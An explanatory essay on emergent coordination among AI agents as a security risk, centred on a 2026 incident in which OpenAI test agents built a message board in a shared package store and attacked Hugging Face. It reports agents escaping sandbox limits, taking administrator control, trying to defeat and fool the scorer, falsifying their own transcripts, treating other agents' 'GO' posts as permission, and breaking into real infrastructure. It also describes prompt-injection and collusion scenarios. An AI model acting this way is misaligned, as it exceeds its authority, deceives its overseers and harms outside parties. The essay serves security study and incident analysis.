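# Emergent collective behaviour in groups of AI agents as a security problem

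## What is emergent behaviour in a group of AI agents, and when does it threaten security?

Emergent behaviour in a group of AI agents is behaviour that arises from the agents' interaction, that no designer specified and that no agent shows alone. Some of it is useful, as when agents settle into a division of labour that nobody assigned. It becomes a security problem when it puts the group at odds with the people who run it, even if nobody attacked the group. Both kinds arise from agents adjusting to one another, and they can look alike from outside.

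An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a task. It is usually a large language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages. A *multi-agent system* is two or more agents that affect one another through messages or a shared environment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, adding that the agents make their own decisions and may hold private information. It also notes that modern agents often communicate in free-form language rather than through a rigid protocol. This makes them harder to monitor, because ordinary language has no list of permitted messages.

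A *shared resource* is anything that several agents can read and change, such as a file store or a database. One agent can notice changes another makes, so the resource can carry messages even if nobody designed it to. Engineers knew this long before language models. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues give the example of drivers on a busy highway, who use horns and blinkers but learn much of what they need from watching how other cars move. They call such a flow of information a hidden channel when the sender is unaware of it and the designers left it out of their models. Operators contain or test agents in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what the agents can reach. If a sandbox cuts off the network but leaves a shared file store open, agents can still communicate through the file store.

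A hypothetical software company runs 200 coding agents. They share a code repository that holds all the company's programs, and a package store where any agent can download reusable code or add its own. Normally, the agents divide the work among themselves and reuse each other's fixes, which the company welcomes.

### Emergence, designed teamwork and mere sums

Not everything the 200 agents do together is emergent. If the company's engineers tell each agent to claim a task before starting it, the resulting division of work is designed. If each agent fetches ten packages a day, the store serves 2,000 a day, a total anyone can calculate by multiplying one agent's figure by 200.

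Now suppose the store sometimes stalls under load, and any agent that finds it down waits until it recovers. In the morning, the agents send requests at scattered times. Each stall leaves a few more agents waiting, and they all send their requests as soon as the store recovers, which causes the next stall. By the afternoon, the outages follow a regular pattern that no engineer designed and that an agent working alone would not produce.

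Kopetz and colleagues define a phenomenon of a whole as emergent if and only if it is of a new kind compared with what its parts do in isolation; otherwise it is *resultant*. Their clearest example is deadlock in a seat-reservation system. A program of type A reserves access to the money and then to the seat, while a program of type B reserves them in the opposite order. Any number of programs of the same type can run together without trouble. When the two types run together, however, an A sometimes holds the money while a B holds the seat. Each then waits for the other, and the system stops permanently, though every program is free of faults when it runs alone. Computer scientists could fully explain deadlock by about 1970, but it still counts as emergent because the definition compares the whole with its isolated parts, regardless of what an observer knows.

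Under this definition, a property can be both emergent and designed. Kopetz and colleagues include the example of a set of computer clocks that keeps common time even when one of them fails. No single clock can do this, and engineers built the set to do it. For security, the narrower sense of emergence, which excludes anything a designer specified, is more useful because specified joint behaviour can be tested against its specification. The outage rhythm at the package store is not described in any document, and no test covers it.

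Rushby (2013), in *On Emergent Misbehavior And How MILS Could Help*, a talk on the design of dependable systems, suspected that emergence in this setting is "more glitter than substance". He argued that a property is emergent until somebody learns to explain it and resultant after that, so the label may reflect only the weakness of current theories. He may well be right, but this barely weakens the case for treating emergence as a security problem. An operator who cannot foresee what a group will do has the same problem whether the cause is a deep fact about wholes and parts or simple ignorance. Rushby also allowed that in complicated systems it may help to treat emergent failures as different in kind from the usual ones.

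### How the idea reached AI security

In 2006 the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul argued in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* that engineers would increasingly meet unwanted emergent behaviour as software grew more complex, interconnected and widespread. He called for research into its causes and for tools to anticipate, detect, diagnose and mitigate it. Rushby notes that Mogul drew his examples mostly from operating systems and networks, and that they involved slowdowns and unfair sharing of resources more often than outright failure. In one example, routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, became synchronised with one another.

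In *11/3 Reviews*, written for a course at Brown University, the student Gomez (2009) accepted that ants and drivers show emergent behaviour, since each decides independently and without seeing the whole. But Gomez argued that software has an author, who generally does have a global view, so behaviour the author failed to predict is a bug. This objection has some force for routers but much less for AI agents, because nobody writes out an agent's decisions in advance and each agent acts on the part of the situation it can see. By Gomez's own criteria, the behaviour of the 200 coding agents is therefore emergent, as that of ants is.

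In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two small teams of learning agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment, the hiders scored +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the reverse. Agents received no reward for touching objects. At first the teams only ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders were dragging boxes together and locking them in place as shelters. About 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters. After another 10 million, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move.

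The researchers expected it to end there, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box first. OpenAI says it had not known that the environment it built allowed some of these strategies, which should concern anyone who relies on a sandbox.

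Only part of this was group behaviour. A single seeker can ride a box, although interaction between the agents created the pressure to discover the trick. The division of labour is a clearer example. Hiders often fetched a box each when they built a shelter, and teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a lone hider did. But the designers encouraged cooperation by rewarding each team as a whole, and left only its form open. The agents also needed hundreds of millions of games to learn these behaviours, whereas language-model agents can adjust to one another within a single task by reading what the others have written. The hide-and-seek results don't show how quickly that happens.

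A 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced the term *multi-agent security* for the security side of the subject. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues published their paper in 2025 and revised it in April 2026. They define the field as the study of security challenges in multi-agent systems, starting with threats that emerge from interaction or grow through it. Their case for a separate field rests largely on the claim that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They explicitly set out to describe threats that the structure of these systems makes possible but that few people have yet seen in practice. Much of the field's catalogue therefore consists of scenarios, which are evidence of what could happen but not of how often it does.

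### Coordination, collusion and compromise

*Coordination* means agents adjusting their actions to one another, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, one coding agent sees that another has started on the login page and takes the search page instead.

*Unsanctioned coordination* is coordination that the people responsible did not permit, whatever its purpose. Say the company wants ten independent opinions on a bug and tells ten agents to work separately. They come across each other's notes in the repository and converge on one answer. No agent meant any harm, but the company now has one opinion where it thinks it has ten. (The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 should also have been working alone.)

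*Collusion* is coordination against the interests of the people the agents serve, or of others, and the agents often conceal it. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a proposed addition to a widely used set of security guidance, gives the example of a checking agent that always accepts a working agent's output because this keeps the success rate high. The two agents can collude this way without ever communicating about it.

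*Compromise* is the state in which an agent or a group no longer acts within its operator's authority. A coding agent is compromised if it follows an instruction in a file comment and copies the company's access keys to an outside server, even if it has coordinated with nobody. The pair that divided up the login and search pages coordinated without being compromised.

Security engineers usually want a system to keep secrets, prevent undetected changes to data, and be available when its users need it. Emergent behaviour threatens security when it makes the system fail at any of these, and it amounts to compromise when the group has also exceeded its authority. The recurring outages at the package store are a borderline case, because the store is down half the afternoon even though every request was permitted.

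### Three sources of a compromised group

A group can become compromised through an outside attacker, through a misbehaving member, or through interaction with no attacker anywhere.

The familiar threat is an outside attacker. A 2025 essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says states or criminals are highly likely to try to exploit communication between agents, for instance by *prompt injection*, planting text that an agent will read and mistake for an instruction. The attacker doesn't have to make any single agent break its rules. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a job split between two models so that neither half looks wrong, but the combined code has a security hole.

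An agent can misbehave without an outside attacker. In another of their scenarios, an agent that carries out tasks overstates its success to the agent that checks them, because an honest report would mean undoing the work and would lower its own score. Nobody has broken into this agent or forged its identity. It holds a valid role, and it has either learned to mislead the checking agent or has a reason within its task to do so.

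Interaction alone can also threaten security, even when no input is malicious. For example, a planning agent passes a goal to a second agent, which rephrases it slightly for a third, and the last one faithfully completes an action that the planner never asked for, although every handover was reasonable. The usual real-world precedent is the flash crash of May 2010. According to SIPRI, escalating interactions among high-speed trading programs contributed to a fifteen-minute collapse of the United States stock market that cost about a trillion dollars. However, Kopetz and colleagues list the crash as an event that is explainable in principle but that nobody had explained in practice, so it is weak evidence about causes.

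Schroeder de Witt and colleagues draw a similar distinction based on where the harmful intent comes from. It can come from human operators, from what the agents have learned, or from a mixture in which people set the aim and agents work out how to achieve it. They point out that the damage may look the same in every case but require different remedies. For example, tighter access controls stop a hostile user but do not fix a badly designed reward. The sources of intent also overlap. Once some agents are compromised, they can draw in others, so a defender may face a growing coalition.

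At the invented company, one agent publishes a small package. Within an hour, 60 of the 200 agents have adopted it. Their programs all contain the same four lines, which make the package load before anything else.

This could be teamwork. A test may have been failing at random for everybody, and the package fixes it only if it loads first. Or an outsider may have planted an instruction in the package's description for every agent to adopt it and pass it on, and the code collects access keys. Or the agent that published the package may have been trying to make its own failing tests count as passes, and told the others it was a repair. Or the four lines may have spread without any agent intending anything improper, because they happen to switch off a slow security check, programs without the check finish sooner, and agents copy from programs that finish.

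A log of who published what and who adopted it would be identical in all four cases. Reading the code would distinguish the cases, but when agents share several hundred fixes in a day, nobody has a reason to start with this one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues go further, arguing that some coordination may be indistinguishable from innocent traffic even to an observer who sees every message.

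## How did agents meant to work alone come to coordinate in 2026?

Something like the package-store example happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox, but the sandboxes all drew on one package store. Agents discovered that they could leave text in it. About 1,200 of them came together on a message board there, and about 700 went on to take part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to cooperate or attacked them. They had a place to write, many had a task that no agent could complete, and other agents' messages gave them something else to try.

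The two main accounts were both published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by three outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one was from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the account of earlier events comes mostly from OpenAI.

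### Notes in a package store

The store ran on Artifactory, a commercial program that keeps copies of software packages so that agents can install them without contacting public sites. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login, and agents could read what others wrote in the store.

OpenAI traces the first notes to broken tasks. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from Google Drive files that its sandbox did not let it open. It spent a long time looking for a way round the block and left a file in the store as a by-product. On 12 May, an agent in another training run lacked a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note asking for an upload. The next day, other agents came across notes like this and began to add their own requests. The shared login already let them write to the store, so they did not have to break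 into anything.

By 26 May, agents were using information from the notes to reach the internet, which OpenAI had forbidden. A month later, agents also took administrator control of the store. In a transcript from 26 June that Wijk and colleagues read, an agent remarks that others with quite different tasks have made a bulletin board and are trying to help each other. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents brought the store down. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weakness that had given agents administrator rights, and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy, which erased every message.

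The first agents in the investigators' records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, agents were writing to each other again.

Two things could explain why the behaviour returned so quickly. Agents may have come up with the idea again, since the store was still there and they could see signs of each other in it. Or they may have learned the habit in training. OpenAI says the agents that found the new channel ran on a model it had trained during the weeks when the old board was in use, and it suspects that teaching models to work with subagents also made the idea more likely. The investigators did not study training, so the only evidence on the second explanation is the company's own account. Under either explanation, deleting the messages did not remove whatever had led agents to write them.

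### The board of 8 July

The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to extract a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Many of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't allow a break-in. The researchers who built ExploitGym put the share at 30 to 40%. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These were 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to work longer were more likely to end up on the board.

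The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed its steps. The agent found that it could create folders in the store using only the permissions for installing packages. Over about seven hours, it concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that agents in other sandboxes were using the same store. It reasoned that some of them might have the same task and might read a folder's name. At 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it created a folder whose name was a request for help.

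Other agents found the folder while looking through the store for their own purposes, and replied by creating folders of their own. They began each name with "zz", apparently because their tool for reading the store listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. PHASEONE10841 did not realise that it had started the exchange, and took the replies as a sign that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment.

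A smaller board, unknown to PHASEONE10841, already existed elsewhere in the store. Agents also passed material to each other through at least two other parts of the store and on outside websites. The main board grew fastest, and many of the agents OpenAI launched in further batches on 10 and 11 July joined it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents, a small minority of those in the test, had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

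### How the agents divided the work

On the first evening, most posts on the board were questions and requests. Agents with identical tasks found each other and formed teams. Larger projects followed because agents with different tasks believed they faced the same obstacle.

Within an hour of the first message, an agent had suggested how to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that the method worked. But agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and took it to mean that the scorer, the program that marks each attempt, would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. Each newcomer learned of this supposed check from agents already on the board. Much of the work that followed, by hundreds of agents over several days, was an attempt to get around it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI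 ran no such check, and the agents could have handed in their flags for full marks.

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined that had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a far larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and left the work to it. The new agent wrote in its reasoning that it should build a way to delegate, "not own everything". It then set out several lines of work: swapping the target programs for easier ones, altering transcripts, and interfering with the scorer. It sent hundreds of assignments to named agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and had dropped to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were busier. These figures are rough because the investigators got them by comparing two ways of counting assignments. Even if they are off by a factor of two, other agents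 made most of the assignments.

The successor's influence reached beyond the agents it messaged, because agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the successor. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

One project shows how the chain worked. An agent can't normally learn how the scorer operates, because the scorer runs only after the agent has submitted its answer and stopped. On 9 July, one agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer started. A few agents tried it, then interest faded. The successor revived the idea and put a series of agents in charge. It told them to recruit others that had nearly used up their budgets, since a mistake could ruin the volunteer's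 own task. Most attempts failed, but early on 11 July a recruit, helped by about a dozen agents, sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

Agents also invented rules for shared work. They marked a message HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and an "owner" was in charge of a file or a project. In one team, only the owner was allowed to replace a certain file. When the file vanished and the owner did not answer, another member looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, waited for any veto, and then restored the file. The owner later thanked it. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began attaching cryptographic signatures to their messages. At least 19 did so, in 429 messages.

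Wijk and colleagues show that the group could assign work, hand it over and settle some disputes, with no human manager and no member in overall control. But the coordination was unreliable. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a riskier plan. Agents ignored holds and overwrote each other's work, and at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general method of fooling the scorer, which was the aim of most of their projects. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination had helped the agents and how much had distracted them.

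### Why 700 agents joined the attack

The attack grew out of these projects. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anybody had a login. The next day, an agent that had taken up the search found working logins exposed on the internet and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent obtained data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent repeated the result, and the news spread on the board. One agent wrote that this mattered more than its current project and set up a place on the board to organise the work.

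Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% of them were already doing something connected with it when the news broke, and over 90% joined. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files were about Hugging Face. New coordinators were sorting agents into "lanes", and the successor of PHASEONE10841 was no longer one of the main coordinators. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the most important coordinators, and nobody has explained why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

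The two reports differ over what the agents were after. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. The investigators used a language model to tag the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. Of these agents, 97 mentioned the scorer's code or information about it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. When each agent was assigned a single main motive, it was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the tagging closely, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Their reading is still more convincing than OpenAI's, because the agents already had a way to produce the flags and thought they still needed a way to make a flag look honestly won.

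Agents considered one another in some of these decisions. Their reasons included direct assignments or a division of labour in 25 of the 100 cases, and helping peers or the group in 21. Agents freely shared discoveries, even those that could not help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw no sign of agents using others' work without contributing. One agent that agreed to an experiment likely to ruin its own run wrote, "We should obey collective."

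Agents also used the presence of others as an excuse. Many wrote that Hugging Face lay outside their task, and some asked whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such text doesn't reliably show what caused a decision, since a model can write a justification for something it would have done anyway. But it does show that these agents didn't think the attack was part of the test.

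Some agents treated the board as able to give permission, which is more worrying for an operator. One found login details for a cloud service, noted that nobody on the board had posted a HOLD, and concluded that it was free to use them. Another wanted to email the owner of a dataset, asked the other agents on the board for consent, and dropped the plan when one vetoed it as a trick on a real person. The veto did some good, but the agent that issued it was itself using a hijacked machine, and the agent that asked had no reason to think OpenAI had approved of any of this. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

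### What people saw, and how they read it

The agents coordinated openly. Their messages were terse and full of abbreviations, but many contained plain words such as HELP, ASK and ASSIGN. Wijk and colleagues judged that fewer than 5% of the non-message entries in the part of the store that served as the main board looked like ordinary use. People at OpenAI saw parts of the coordination several times, but each time they dealt with something other than the coordination itself.

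The table follows the sequence that OpenAI gives.

| Date in 2026 | What was there to see | Who saw it | How they read or handled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | A team inside OpenAI | The board stayed in use |
| 27 June | A scan of the research network, which led back to an ExploitGym run with an improvised message board | Incident responders | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
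| 4–5 July | The store's outage, then an unauthorised user and signs of administrator control | Incident responders | As a compromise of the store's software, to repair and report to its maker |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a security incident | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face | As a possible danger to its own data |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts connected with the store | OpenAI's security monitoring | As an internal problem with no link to Hugging Face |
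| 20 July | Hugging Face logins among files that agents had saved | Both companies | As a single incident |

The investigation of 5 July, six days before the attack, came closest to preventing it. Responders examined a heavily damaged store and correctly identified the flaw that had let agents take control of it. Responders had already described the store as a message board on 27 June, but the board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. The company fixed the flaw, but the agents still had a place to write. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

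The sequence ended partly by luck. Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen logins and heard that they had already been cancelled.

OpenAI had switched off several safeguards for the test. The most important were the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products, since it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The agents also ran without the product's standing instructions and without *auto-review*, in which a second model examines risky actions before they go ahead. In trials after the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested, and that a product's usual software and instructions could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. These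 results are preliminary and come from the company that sells the product. They also concern the actions of individual agents, and auto-review may not flag an agent that posts a question in a shared folder. The network's ordinary security monitoring was on throughout and raised the alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

Outsiders were slower still to learn that a group of agents had done this. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and mentioned several models. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported what Hugging Face's staff had seen and referred to "the agent" in the singular. The company first described the message board in public on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to a later article in Fortune (2026). Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* to having been no better prepared. Cotra had seen reports that agents left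 each other notes, but assumed that journalists had misunderstood the summaries models write for themselves when their memory fills up.

The agents left some of the evidence on the public internet. To get round the limits on their access, they had created almost a million links on a public link-shortening service, with pieces of code in them. Three founders of a start-up called Parse found some of these links in September, after learning that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. With five other researchers, they decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code and published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* on 25 September. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found in July. It had known that the attack involved link shorteners, but not about these links, which had been public for more than two months. The researchers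 also connect the July agents with others that had used outside websites to share answers in a different test. If they are right, this behaviour was not confined to ExploitGym or to one package store.

### How good the evidence is

The scale of the coordination is well established. The investigators had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

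Wijk and colleagues came close to having much less evidence. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. After the second, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A check suggested that these contained only about 30% of the messages about the attack. They received nearly everything only on the third visit, in mid-August. On their second-to-last day there, they discovered that agents had successfully falsified their own records.

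The altered records do limited damage to the evidence, at least for July's main events. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, and only rarely people. A successful large deception would be hard to find, but the investigators argue that they would then expect to see some partly successful attempts, and they saw none. The board is a slightly weaker record because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had again held administrator rights over the store and could have changed or deleted entries.

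The interpretation of the transcripts is the weaker part of the evidence. Most transcripts were too long for anybody to read, often millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, analyse them. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second instance of the model then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the code. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have. They worried that its summaries made the agents look better intentioned and better organised than they were. That concern applies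 directly to the figures for motives and assignments, but hardly to the number of messages.

The terms of the inquiry limited it further. OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential material from the text, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. Their brief did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how training had shaped the behaviour. On those questions, and on who knew what before 7 July, there is little evidence beyond OpenAI's own account.

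### The British tests later that month

A second, much smaller case came within two weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran two simulated computer networks 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The worst was an attempt to use invented identities to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code.

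Coordination played a smaller part. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and materials there with instructions for use, and later agents found and used them. Mythos 5 probably wrote the messages, since it took nearly all the unauthorised actions. But AISI's summary does not name the model behind the agents that responded, so it is not clear that copies of Mythos 5 worked together. The summary also does not describe anything like OpenAI's board, with its assignments and coordinators.

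The circumstances at AISI were still similar to those at OpenAI. AISI had also switched off the cyber classifiers. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think that it could not succeed within the rules, though other agents went beyond the rules even when they had everything they needed. Independent agents with the same task could also read and write in a shared place. At OpenAI this was a store that the company had overlooked, while AISI had deliberately given its agents access to the public internet, so none of them had to escape from a sandbox to leave a message.

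AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. It discovered the problem on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had already gone on for three days. What the agents had left for each other was still there after the runs stopped, and AISI needed GitHub's help to remove it, whereas OpenAI could wipe its own store.

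## What can a group of agents do that its members cannot?

A group of agents can pool what its members find out, divide up work that none of them could finish alone, and end up pursuing a goal that nobody gave to any of them. The agents on OpenAI's message board seem to have done all of this, but it was an accident with no control group, so it is hard to tell how much working as a group added. In several experiments that do compare groups with single agents, the group sometimes does much better and sometimes much worse.

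### Pooled capability

Models with different strengths can do together what neither can do alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, combined two models to write code with a deliberate security hole. The combination succeeded in 43% of attempts, while neither model alone succeeded in more than about 3%. But the researchers split the work themselves, and a group that runs on a single model has no differences in strengths to combine.

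*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test with copies of one model. The company gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security holes in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could post to a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating with each other.

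With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 holes and the independent agents found 21, but the coordinated agents also used 27 million tokens, against 6.5 million. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and are a common measure of computing use.) The coordinated group still found about three times as many holes per token. However, roughly half of its finds were outside the core directories, which the independent agents had been told to search. If only finds in the core directories count, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable per token.

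So most of the apparent advantage came from more computing and more places to look. The test can't show whether coordination helped the agents choose those places, because the independent agents couldn't choose theirs. It might have helped, since copies of one model tend to make the same decisions and so risk all searching the same place, and a forum could let them notice this and spread out. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their branch of the shared code the same name. But communication doesn't reliably prevent this kind of duplication. When Anthropic asked a group of agents that could communicate to build impressive things, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

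The coordinated group found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, so a defender would benefit from using both methods.

Anderson (2026), a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that coordination matters less in a search like this than in a real attack, because any agent that reads a piece of code can find a flaw in it. Agents that work in parallel during a live attack can take more actions before the defenders respond. They can also prompt each other, which helps because models rarely connect findings from different fields unprompted, even when they have the knowledge to do so. If one agent asks another to look for a particular weakness, the group may chain together flaws that neither would have combined alone.

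Anderson offers no measurements to support this argument, but the attack on Hugging Face fits it. About twelve hours after one agent first read data from a Hugging Face server, a different agent was running its own commands there. Wijk and colleagues also judge that the group reached results that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, often because some agents were willing to sacrifice their own tasks. For instance, the group had built easier versions of the programs that agents had to break into, and wanted to know whether the package store would supply one if the original went down. Several agents volunteered to crash their own targets to find out, although they could not get them back if the idea failed. A lone agent could try this only once, and would have nobody to tell the result. Agents that recruited volunteers sometimes pressed them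 hard, reminding one that its own score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others.

Testing one agent, even with a generous budget, does not show the most a group can do. Capping each agent's computing does not limit the group either, because an agent that runs out of computing can hand over its notes, as the founder of OpenAI's message board did.

Pooling information can also fail badly. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, and each of the deciding facts was known to only one agent. After discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

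Another of these experiments led to a problem much like the outages at the invented package store. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. The effect was much like an attack meant to take the system down. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

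### Division of labour and deference

In the search for security holes, an agent that missed one did not spoil the others' work, but coordination is harder when agents build on each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours writing a text-based fantasy game. In the largest groups, agents running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted because the changes kept conflicting. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 did well at both sharing files and getting changes accepted.

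Anthropic also tried naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were bad in every version. At OpenAI, by contrast, hundreds of agents took assignments from other agents they had never dealt with, although nobody had appointed a manager.

Training may explain part of this. OpenAI trains its most advanced models to work in teams. A model can use a collaboration tool to launch a few *subagents*, agents that each take on part of the job, and exchange messages with them. A subagent gets its task from another model, so it has to learn to treat that model's messages as work to do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, cooperation carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. The company found rare cases in its training records where agents improvised their own channels and training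 reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

These records are about agents talking to each other, which they can do without obeying each other. Anderson writes that OpenAI believes subagent training also played an important part in making agents defer to each other. Wijk and colleagues report a similar suggestion from one researcher but did not investigate it. The explanation is plausible because an assignment on the message board looked much like one from a legitimate coordinator.

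Agents may also have accepted work because they expected it to be useful. At the Black Hat conference, Eric Wallace of OpenAI said that agents with different tasks reasoned that helping the group "could save everyone time" (SC Media, *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’*, 2026). If subagent training is the main cause, a developer can change it, but if agents learn to cooperate because cooperation helps with hard tasks generally, the habit could return under many kinds of training. Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission in the British tests, and that knowing how Anthropic trains them would help decide between these explanations.

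*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that deferred to another agent with no authority to approve its actions. The first agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's system, but paused because it reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. The second agent then posted GO on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead. But OpenAI also quotes other agents that called the attack unethical and left, and says that some even took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

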